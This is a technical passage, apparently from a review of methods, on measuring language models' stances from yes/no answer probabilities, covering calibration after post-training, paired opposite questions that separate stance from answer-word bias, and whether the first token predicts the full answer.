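H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its unpredictability, and N is the output's length in tokens. A branching factor of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. For a single choice between yes and no, a yes share of 0.60 gives a branching factor of 1.96, and a yes share of 0.01 gives 1.06.

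In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, post-training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5. The drop was largest at the beginning of the response, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Yes/no measurements usually use that position, but a lower branching factor need not make the yes share more extreme. Suppose a base model spreads its probability evenly over a dozen openings, including "Yes" and "No", and its post-trained version always opens with "Yes" or "No", each half of the time. The branching factor falls from about 12 to 2 and the valid mass rises, but the yes share stays at 50%.

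Supervised fine-tuning often contributes more to this narrowing than preference training does. On a story-writing task, it reduced the branching factor of the 7B OLMo 2 model by 42.3%, compared with 20.5% for DPO, though DPO had the larger effect in the 13B model. In a separate public pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it only to 2.17. In the Llama pipeline on MedMCQA, however, ECE rose sharply with DPO. Perhaps supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches one style of response, while preference training makes the model commit to one answer, but this is only a guess because the comparisons involve different models and tasks.

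A comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B gave no clear sign that rephrasing a question matters less after post-training, as it should if post-training simply makes a model surer of its views. Cox and colleagues sampled 12 answers per question from each version, spread over several paraphrases, and calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from differences between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six samples of each, that share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Sampling noise alone would produce a share of about 16.7% in a model that ignored the phrasing. With six paraphrases, the two versions differed by only about one point.

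Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to phrasing, but sharpening could produce the same result. If the chat model's answers vary less within each phrasing, the same amount of variation between phrasings makes up a larger share of the total.

Sharpening also magnifies small effects of phrasing. Suppose a base model's yes share is 0.60 for one paraphrase of a question and 0.40 for another. If post-training multiplies both log-odds by ten, the shares become 0.98 and 0.02. A slight dependence on wording then looks like two firm, opposite opinions.

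Averaging over paraphrases helps more after post-training. Cox and colleagues measured how well a model's uncertainty separates right from wrong answers on TriviaQA. When they spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases instead of using one, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat model but stayed at about 0.88 for the base model.

### Correcting the split with a temperature

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which for a yes/no question divides the log-odds by a temperature τ chosen to improve calibration. With τ = 3, log-odds of −4.6 become −1.53, and the yes share rises from 0.01 to 0.18. A τ of about 2.1 would lower the base model's 70% confidence to match its 60% accuracy.

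Researchers normally choose the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers. DACA, a method Luo and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require known answers because it chooses the τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. It uses only questions on which both models favour the same answer. If the base model's yes share is 0.20 and the post-trained model's is 0.01, a τ of 3.3 raises the post-trained model's share to 0.20.

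Questions on which the base and post-trained models favor different answers would distort the fitted temperature. Suppose the base model's yes share is 0.60 and the post-trained model's is 0.01. No temperature can move 0.01 past 0.50, so the best match is an infinite τ. Enough questions like this would raise the shared τ too far and make the post-trained model underconfident on the other questions.

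DACA reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct across the 57 subjects of MMLU from 23.68% to 8.60%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which used a small labelled set for each subject, reduced it to 9.75%. The reference model can come from another developer. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%.

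In one of the tests, models answered questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The probability they gave to "yes" served as their confidence. DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%. Some of the overconfidence in such tests may come from the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

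DACA ignores the questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree, which can be a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Their method, also called SupportCal, keeps these questions but gives them less weight. The weight depends on the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer, divided by its probability for its most likely answer. If the post-trained model answers no and the base model's yes share is 0.60, this ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. If the base model's yes share is 0.95, the ratio is 0.05. SupportCal then multiplies the ratio by its average across several other base models.

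Across 12 models on MedMCQA, average ECE was 31.9% without correction, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. Average ECE after correction was much higher on tweet sentiment classification, at 16.6% with DACA and 15.1% with SupportCal.

DiCal, the method in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also uses the model's intermediate layers. It was called Dual-Align in the paper's first version. The team converted the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B agreed, their probabilities stayed similar through the layers, and post-training mainly raised the final confidence. When they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

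As the two versions diverge more sharply, DiCal shifts from matching the base model's final probabilities to matching how evenly each model's support for its own answer is spread over the later layers. On MMLU, this cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 1.5% for temperature scaling with labels. Another approach, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), can have the base model re-evaluate the post-trained model's answers.

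### What carries over to stances

DACA, SupportCal and DiCal each produce a single temperature, which can't remove a response bias because it never changes which answer a model favours. Suppose a model mildly supports a proposal but has a stronger preference for the word "no". Its log-odds of "yes" are −1 when asked whether to adopt the proposal and −3 when asked whether to reject it. The stance contributes +1 to the first and −1 to the second, and the word preference contributes −2 to both. Dividing by a temperature of τ = 2 changes the log-odds to −0.5 and −1.5. The model still favours "no" both times, and its word preference is still twice as strong as its stance.

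The correction can even hide the problem. The yes shares for the two opposite questions should add up to 1, but their sum is 0.32 before the correction and 0.56 after it. A high enough temperature brings the sum close to 1 for any model, because it moves every yes share towards one half.

A temperature is also the wrong correction for some of the changes post-training makes. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature undoes a multiplication, but a reward gap adds to the log-odds. The two changes are equivalent only if the gap is proportional to the log-odds the model already had, and there is little reason to expect that on contested questions. There is also little reason to expect a temperature τ fitted on medical exams to suit questions about euthanasia.

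It is also unclear what the corrected number should match. If a yes share of 0.01 already matches how often the model writes "yes", raising it to 0.18 makes it a worse estimate of that frequency. If the number should match public opinion instead, the base model cannot replace a survey, because its calibration on facts does not show that its yes shares match what the public thinks.

When the base and post-trained models disagree on an opinion question, the disagreement may reflect a stance that post-training installed. DACA would leave that question out when choosing τ but still apply τ to it afterwards, making the new stance look weaker for no good reason. The base model's narrower range of yes shares is also not always a sensible target. In Haller and colleagues' questionnaire, the wider spread after post-training partly reflected better predictions of what individual politicians would say.

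### Two readings of a yes share

Whether a yes share of 0.01 needs correcting depends on what it describes. One can read a base model's yes share as a mixture of the writers who might have produced the text:

yes share = Σ_w P(writer w | text so far) × P(yes | writer w)

On this mixture reading, a yes share of 0.60 means that about 60% of the likely writers would say yes. A post-trained model's yes share can instead describe the policy of a single character, the assistant. A share of 0.01 then means that the assistant almost always says no, and it doesn't indicate how many people agree. In that case the two numbers describe different things, so a change from 0.60 to 0.01 doesn't mean that one opinion hardened.

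The training loss supports the mixture reading, since it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. An experiment by Yang and colleagues also fits this reading. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write a response, but whenever it was unsure of the next token, the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. If the base model represents many writers, a few assistant-like words make an assistant-like writer more probable, and the text becomes easier to predict because one writer varies less than many.

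But a yes share alone does not always distinguish a mixture of opinions from the model's own uncertainty. On a trivia question, nearly all informed writers would give the same answer, so a yes share of 0.60 mostly reflects the model's uncertainty about what that answer is. On a moral question, 0.60 could mean that writers are divided, or that the model is uncertain which way a fairly united group leans.

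Some results from base models also fit the mixture reading poorly. A mixture should shift when the prompt describes the writer, but the base 70B Llama's predictions hardly distinguished one Swiss politician from another, even with 60 of each one's answers in the prompt. The base 8B model answered 91% of a balanced set of reading-comprehension questions with the same word, which no plausible group of writers would do. Even a perfect mixture would represent authors of web text, including novelists and other language models, rather than any population a survey might sample.

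The policy reading fits the fact that post-training trains the model to produce the assistant's turns. It also fits the stability of many wrong answers, which resembles a character holding a fixed, mistaken belief. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more responses to each question that a post-trained model had got wrong with high confidence, and 68.4% of the errors kept recurring.

A character with settled views should also give the same answer to a reworded question. Cox and colleagues' results are evidence against this, although sharpening may explain part of them. If removing the chat template eliminates much of the model's extra confidence, the character may exist mainly when the template is present. The policy may also retain some of the mixture, because the training objective leaves the reference model's log-odds unchanged when raters are indifferent between yes and no. A post-trained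 yes share of 0.55 may therefore still come largely from the training text.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that post-training steers the model towards predictable continuations that the base model already contains. This would connect the two readings, because the assistant would be one of the base model's many possible writers, made much more probable by post-training. However, their experiment measured how many continuations remained plausible, not which stances they expressed. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model different stances by fine-tuning it on different demonstrations, so if the assistant was already one of those writers, its opinions were probably not fixed in the base model.

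## How to separate a stance from a preference for the answer word

A preference for the word "no" distorts a yes share, whether the share describes many possible writers or a single assistant, and adjusting the temperature can't remove that preference. Researchers can measure and remove it using pairs of opposite questions, like those Cheung and colleagues asked about moral dilemmas.

### Verdict, word and position

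Suppose a model answers "no" to the prompt "Do you approve of the plan? Answer yes or no". It might disapprove of the plan, but it might also favor the word "no" or whichever option comes last. A single question isn't enough to tell which.

A model's preference for a label or a position can easily look like a moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which Llama 2 7B chat decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The original prompts labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the answers seemed to show preferences about age, sex, social status and six other attributes. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all these preferences reversed, and the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. The program that generated the scenarios had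 also distributed the attributes unevenly between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a preference for saving a certain kind of person.

In multiple-choice questions, a model's bias toward an option often depends more on the option's label than on its position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-30B 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. With GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters among the positions barely reduced the imbalance, while removing the letters nearly eliminated it.

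### Asking the opposite question

The paired method needs two numbers, each a share of the valid mass:

p+ = P(yes | "Do you approve?")

p− = P(no | "Do you oppose?")

Both measure approval, so a model with a stance and no response bias should give the same value twice. The stance z and the bias b are

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

and both run from −1 to +1. If a model says yes with the same probability y whatever the question, then p+ = y and p− = 1 − y, so z is zero and b is 2y − 1. If only its view of the plan affects its answers, p+ equals p− and b is zero.

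Suppose the yes share is 0.30 for "Do you approve?" and 0.20 for "Do you oppose?". The no share for the second question, p−, is then 0.80, so the stance is z = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = +0.10 and the answer-word preference is b = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. The model leans slightly towards approval and much more strongly towards answering "no". Someone who asked only the first question would wrongly report that the model disapproves.

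A large bias leaves little room for a stance, because the absolute values of z and b can't add up to more than 1. If b is −0.90, z must lie between −0.10 and +0.10, however clear the model's view might be in another format.

Psychologists have long asked people opposite questions, because some respondents agree with almost anything. Braun cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in surveys. A personality questionnaire will therefore contain both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item questionnaire of this kind to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with 20,993 people.

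People who agreed more with the statements about worrying tended to agree less with the opposite statements, with a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree more with the other too. If ρ is this correlation, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents, or 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five personality traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so no single correction would work for all of them.

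Meyer and colleagues also show that consistent answers are poor evidence of a stance when every question is worded so that the same answer indicates the same stance. On such questionnaires, the models scored 0.85 to 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. Researchers would normally take scores that high as a sign of a real trait. On balanced questionnaires, where half the questions are worded in the opposite direction, the average correlation between a model's answers to different items fell to about zero.

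### The same calculation in log-odds

Stance and bias can also be calculated from the log-odds of yes:

stance = ½ [log-odds(yes | approve?) − log-odds(yes | oppose?)]

bias = ½ [log-odds(yes | approve?) + log-odds(yes | oppose?)]

In the example, the log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, so the stance is +0.27 and the bias is −1.12. For a single pair of questions, the two forms always give the same signs, but they can give very different sizes when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, if a model has the same bias of −1.12 but a much stronger stance of +4, p+ is 0.947 and p− is 0.994. Then b is only −0.05, although the log-odds bias towards "no" hasn't changed.

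The log-odds form is better if the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Zheng and colleagues make an equivalent assumption for option letters by treating the observed probability as a preference for the letter multiplied by a preference for the content, a product that becomes a sum in log-odds. The log-odds form is also better for comparing a base model with its post-trained version, since sharpening alone can change b. If post-training triples every log-odds, the stance and the bias both triple, and their ratio stays the same.

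The probability form is safer with sampled answers, because the log-odds would be infinite if all 20 of 20 samples gave the same answer. It is also less sensitive to small errors in very low probabilities, such as those caused by forgetting to count one spelling of an answer.

### Choosing the opposite

The method assumes that the two questions are exact opposites, but "approve" and "oppose" aren't quite, because someone with no view of the plan could reasonably say no to both. Then p+ is 0, p− is 1, z is 0 and b is −1, which looks like a total preference for the word "no" but may just be neutrality.

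Negating the question is worse than using a pair of opposite words, such as "right" and "wrong", because "yes" to "Do you not agree?" could mean "I agree" or "I don't". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, mostly about short moral stories. In English, "yes" to "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?" meant "I agree" or "I oppose" only 22% of the time, but "yes" to a "Don't you think" question affirmed the view in the question 99% of the time.

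With such pairs, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", by an average of 0.22 on the scale of b. (The paper reports −0.11 because it halves the difference.) Some of this lean may be neutrality too, since an act can be neither right nor wrong. More than half of the variation in the size of the lean was specific to the combination of model and language, so a correction worked out in English may not suit the same model in German.

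Replacing yes and no with letters did not solve the problem either. When the letters stood for full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", all 48 combinations showed a preference for the statement that repeated the question's term. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend balancing both the wording and the order of the options, but caution that the two resulting numbers do not fully separate judgement from bias.

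The bias must also be equally strong in both wordings. If the bias towards "no" is stronger by 1 unit of log-odds after "approve" than after "oppose", the estimated stance will be 0.5 units too low. Using several pairs of verbs makes it less likely that one unusual pair determines the result.

### Twenty dilemmas, ten frontier models

Even with perfect opposites, b combines preferences for a word, for a position and for affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang designed an experiment to separate these preferences, using 20 moral dilemmas that each set a cost-benefit choice, such as sacrificing one person to save several, against a moral rule. Ten frontier models answered in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they allowed. The 1.35 million trials were separate requests at temperature 1, so the probabilities are frequencies of sampled answers, not token probabilities.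 The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

To isolate position, Huang crossed "approve" and "oppose" with the order of the options, "yes or no" and "no or yes". A preference for a word pushes b the same way in both orders, while a preference for a position changes direction. Hence

word component = ½ (b with yes first + b with no first)

position component = ½ (b with yes first − b with no first)

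and the two add up to the b that a researcher would get from the usual order, "yes or no".

Even with the order balanced, the word "yes" is still tied to the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and tested all eight combinations of verb, letter meaning and letter order. The models can also favour a letter (Claude Opus 5 without thinking leaned towards B by 0.32), but this bias and the stance both cancel across the eight versions. Any remaining lean is towards the affirmative or negative verdict itself.

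Two models from this experiment show very different profiles. Negative numbers mean a lean towards "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total b, yes first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Affirmative verdict (measured with letters) | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias is large but superficial. Writing "no or yes" in the prompt instead of "yes or no" would reduce it from −0.91 to −0.49. Luna looks almost unbiased on yes/no questions, but when it had to answer with letters, it chose the letter that meant "yes" 71% of the time. A stance alone would give 50% in this design. A test that only asked opposite yes/no questions would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model in the study and Luna as one of the best.

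Neutrality probably doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's result. A neutral model should also choose the negative verdict in both wordings when it answers with letters, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet its word component was only −0.03. The size of Sonnet 4.5's bias is less certain, because only 43% of its planned sets of matched yes/no answers were complete and readable.

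Luna's preference for affirming may not be present in yes/no questions, although Huang describes it as concealed by the near-zero total. The model affirms by saying "yes" in these questions, so a preference for affirming should also raise the word component, but Luna's word component was about zero. Either a preference of similar size for the word "no" cancelled the preference for affirming, or the preference for affirming appears only when other labels replace yes and no. It appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang fully crossed, at every level of reasoning, with sizes from +0.16 to +0.42.

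The preference also depends on how Huang reversed the question. In a further test, Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite course of action instead of swapping one verb. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. Its average stance changed much less, from −0.16 to −0.11, so for Luna the stance was a more robust result than the breakdown of the bias. In Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the rewritten questions increased the word bias and moved the estimated stances towards zero, as expected when a large b limits the size of z.

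Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's total by 0.70. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but its total stayed at about −0.08. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its answers.

Huang didn't test any base models, so the experiment can't show which of these biases came from post-training. With open-weight models, a researcher could run the same pairs on a model before and after post-training and read p+ and p− directly from the token probabilities. The base model would need a few example answers in its prompt, balanced between yes and no.

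### How firm answers hide a bias

A small b can mean that a model has little bias, or that its views on the chosen questions are too firm for the bias to show. To tell these apart, Huang measured stance without using yes or no. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with several wordings and with the ends of the scale reversed. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

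The ratings also depended on the wording, but much less than the yes/no answers did. Across equivalent versions, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, while the yes/no bias reached 0.91. Huang then fitted

p+ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p− = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The susceptibility m is the size of the bias in units of θ. The decisiveness parameter s sets how quickly the answers change from no to yes as θ rises, and a small s means an abrupt change. In this model, the log-odds form of the paired method gives a stance of θ/s and a bias of m/s. Yes/no answers alone therefore can't separate susceptibility from decisiveness, which is why the fit needs the ratings.

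Suppose m is −0.1 and s is 0.1. On a dilemma where θ is 0, p+ is 0.27 and p− is 0.73, so b is −0.46. Where θ is 0.6, p+ is 0.993 and p− is 0.999, so b is −0.006. The model has the same m in both cases, but its stance in the second is strong enough to keep b near zero. A questionnaire full of easy moral questions would therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

Huang found three configurations with similarly small totals but different explanations:

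- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a bias had every chance to show. Its fitted m for the answer word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, which still allows a moderate bias.
- Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. The fit attributes its small total to a push towards the word "no" and an opposing push towards the first option.
- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03. Its answers switched so abruptly that the data say little about m.

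The fit also predicted the average bias on new questions fairly well. Before looking at Haiku 4.5's yes/no answers to ten new dilemmas, Huang predicted a word component of −0.44 and a position component of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have done better for position.

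### Reading the decision from free text

If the answer format causes the bias, another option is to drop the format. Huang had the models state in their own words what they would do, and a separate model then classified each answer by the course of action it chose. Models from two developers each classified 23,035 answers from 21 configurations, and they agreed on 99.3% of them. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer had chosen a course of action, never about which one. Both classified 97.5% of the answers as choosing one.

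Across the dilemmas, the stance in the free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance from the ratings, and the same correlation with the stance from the balanced yes/no and letter questions. The second result is good evidence for the paired method, which recovered much the same ordering of dilemmas from answers that were often heavily biased. But a correlation does not measure whether two methods agree on how far each stance leans. If one method made every stance 0.2 more favourable to the cost-benefit choice, the correlation would stay the same, even though the stance on some dilemmas near a tie would switch sides.

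### Subtracting the answer to an empty question

An older correction needs only one wording. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, called it contextual calibration. They gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled as negative and positive, followed by a third "review" that consisted only of "N/A". An unbiased model should split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides the probability of each label by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. In log-odds,

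corrected log-odds = log-odds − log-odds for the empty input

If a real review gets 60% for "Positive", the corrected figure is 48%, so the predicted label changes. "Calibration" here means zeroing an instrument, such as a kitchen scale, and is unrelated to factual calibration.

The method raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with known answers. Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over three empty inputs, because the choice of empty input affects the result. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

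An empty input can itself favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model leans towards saying that it does, perhaps because the two texts are identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes using random words from the task's own texts as the input instead. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Bhatt and Ivanova found that contextual calibration increased the bias of the base Llama 3.1 8B on all four groups of subjects and cut its accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points.

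For stances, it is hard to say how an unbiased model would answer the empty question. "No" is a sensible reply to both "Do you approve of N/A?" and "Do you oppose N/A?", because there is nothing to approve of or oppose. A low yes share on the empty question may therefore reflect its lack of content rather than a preference for the word "no".

In the earlier example, the yes shares were 0.30 for "approve" and 0.20 for "oppose". If the empty question also has a yes share of 0.20, the correction raises these to 0.63 and 0.50. The model now seems to approve of the plan when asked about approval, but seems undecided when asked about opposition. The difference between the two log-odds hasn't changed, so the paired stance is still +0.27. The paired method cancels any fixed amount that a correction subtracts from both log-odds, whereas a stance measured with one wording includes any error in that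 amount.

### Why an average needs a balanced set

Bhatt and Ivanova's correction instead subtracts the model's average answer over a balanced set of factual questions. To see what happens without the balance, write the log-odds of yes on question i as

L_i = a + t_i

where a is the response bias and t_i is the effect of the question's content. The average over all the questions is a plus the average of the t_i. Subtracting it leaves

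L_i − average L = t_i − average t

This removes the bias a, but it also removes the average effect of the content, which is near zero only if the set is balanced. The method in *Batch Calibration* doesn't use correct answers, yet it raised the base Llama model's accuracy on the bAbI reading questions by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 28.9 for Bhatt and Ivanova's method. The bAbI set was already balanced, so the average over its questions was a reasonable estimate of the bias even without the correct answers.

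Suppose a model has no response bias and opposes ten proposals, eight with log-odds of −2 and two with log-odds of −1. The average is −1.8. Subtracting it gives −0.2 for the eight and +0.8 for the two, so after the correction the model appears to support two proposals that it opposes and to be nearly neutral on the rest. This error can't be detected from the ten numbers alone, because a model with a bias of −1.8 and stances of −0.2 and +0.8 would have produced the same answers.

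Opinion questions have no answer key to settle whether a model's answers reflect its stances or a preference for the answer word. A list of five proposals that most people support and five that most people oppose can't replace one, because using it that way assumes that the model, like the public, supports half the list. Whether it does is often what the researcher wants to find out.

Opposite wordings balance the questions without an answer key. If each proposal appears once with "approve" and once with "oppose", its content adds t_i to the log-odds of yes in one version and subtracts t_i in the other. The content effects then average to zero whatever the model's stance, so the average log-odds over all the questions is the bias. For the ten proposals, a model that really opposes them would have log-odds of +2 and +1 on the "oppose" versions. Its average over both versions would be zero,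 so correcting for bias would leave its stance intact. The model with a bias of −1.8 would have log-odds of −1.6 and −2.6 on the "oppose" versions, and its average would be −1.8.

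## Whether the first token predicts the full answer

Balanced pairs of questions remove a preference for "yes" or "no", but the stance is still measured from the first token alone. Users read the whole answer, which may open with neither word, turn into a refusal or contradict its first word. The first token is a good guide to the full answer only if its yes share equals the fraction of full answers that say yes (behavioural match).

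### When the two have to agree

If a researcher samples full answers at temperature 1, the expected fraction that say yes is

fraction yes = Σ_t P(t) × P(answer says yes | it opens with t)

where the sum runs over every possible first token t. Suppose a model always opens with "yes" or "no" and never goes on to contradict that word. Then only "yes" contributes to the sum, and the fraction equals the yes share exactly. The match is simple arithmetic in this case, so it would be surprising to find anything else.

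Suppose the first token is "yes" with probability 0.30 and "no" with probability 0.20, and the other half of the answers start with another token. If a tenth of those eventually say yes, half say no and the rest refuse, then 35% of all answers say yes, 45% say no and 20% refuse. The yes share of the two first-token probabilities is 0.60, although no is the more common answer.

First-token probabilities that match a model's behaviour at one temperature may not match it at another. At temperature 0, software always picks the most likely token, so a model that opens only with "yes" or "no" and has a yes share of 0.60 starts every answer with "yes".

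### The mismatch in older chat models

The best-known evidence of a mismatch between the first token and the full answer comes from *My Answer is C*, which tested six tuned models in 2024: three sizes of Llama 2 chat, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. The models answered 414 multiple-choice opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with the options in ten orders. The paper compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice in the model's full answer, generated at temperature 0. A classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labelled answers identified the choice in the text.

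The first token and the full answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7B Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the 70B model. Two random guesses among four options would disagree 75% of the time. Refusals were a major cause of the mismatch. The 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the time, while the 70B model refused less than 10% of the time. But a considerable part of the mismatch was unrelated to refusals.

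Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between the first token and the full answer in five of the six. Showing them the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C" worked less well than the instruction in five of the six. With the dummy question, the 70B Llama model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with the instruction. The choices in its text were spread more evenly, so the example changed the first-token measurement much more than the model's answers.

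The text was also more consistent across the ten orders of the options in five of the six models. For the 7B Llama model, this is probably partly due to its refusals, since a refusal can stay the same whatever the order.

In *Look at the Text*, the same group (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) then tested which of the two readouts is better, using questions with known answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They asked four tuned models to reply with only a letter. The last two columns below give the entropy of a model's answers across different orderings of the options. The entropy is zero if the answer never changes.

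| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The choice between reading the first token and reading the full text hardly matters when the two mostly agree, as in Mistral, but the text is more accurate and more stable when they often disagree. They disagreed partly because Gemma usually opened with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the first token came before the answer. Reading the second or third token instead helped only slightly. In the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the text answers were less biased toward particular letters than the first-token answers, even after a correction for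 letter bias.

### A near-perfect match in OLMo

A 2025 check on a newer model came out very differently. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had models answer survey questions as members of various demographic groups, and used log-probabilities to build the distribution of answers. To validate this, they had the 7B instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 answer each question 100 times and recorded which option it chose in its text. The average Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.025. (Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn one distribution into the other.)

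On a yes/no question, a distance of 0.034 would be a difference of 3.4 percentage points in the share of yes answers. With 100 samples and a fairly even split, chance alone produces an average difference of about 4 points. So the check found little or no disagreement beyond sampling noise.

The two results differ partly because they use different measures. *My Answer is C* counted how often the top choices differed, and a tiny change can reverse the top choice when two options are nearly tied. Lutz and colleagues compared whole distributions, which the same change would barely affect. But near-ties can't explain a mismatch of 66%, especially when half of the answers may be refusals.

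The more important difference is probably how the models begin their answers. OLMo's close match suggests that it usually named an option immediately. A persona may also make refusals less likely, because the prompt asks what a member of some group would say rather than what the assistant thinks. When Lutz and colleagues asked for self-descriptions and social media bios, OLMo 2 7B refused or answered as an AI in at most 2.4% of cases, while Gemma 3 27B did so in up to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt and group. The study used log-probabilities for all five models but checked them against sampled answers only in OLMo, so the close match may not hold for Gemma.

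In newer models, the first token can match the full answer well without a persona. When Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer reading questions with a letter, the most probable option was the one the model gave in its written answer every time that answer was readable. The same models also had some of the worst failures of valid mass when the prompt quoted a second question. A good match therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and researchers should check it again whenever either changes.

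### When the model reasons first

A model that reasons before it answers has no single first token to measure. A researcher can close the reasoning block and force an immediate answer, but users may never see that answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off.

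Ariel and colleagues measured how much a forced answer can differ from one the model gives freely. They asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer to each problem. On competition mathematics, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time, and these longer answers often contained reasoning. The longer answers were correct 38.0% of the time. When the researchers forced an answer to the same questions with a prefill and a limit of 16 tokens, 17.7% were correct.

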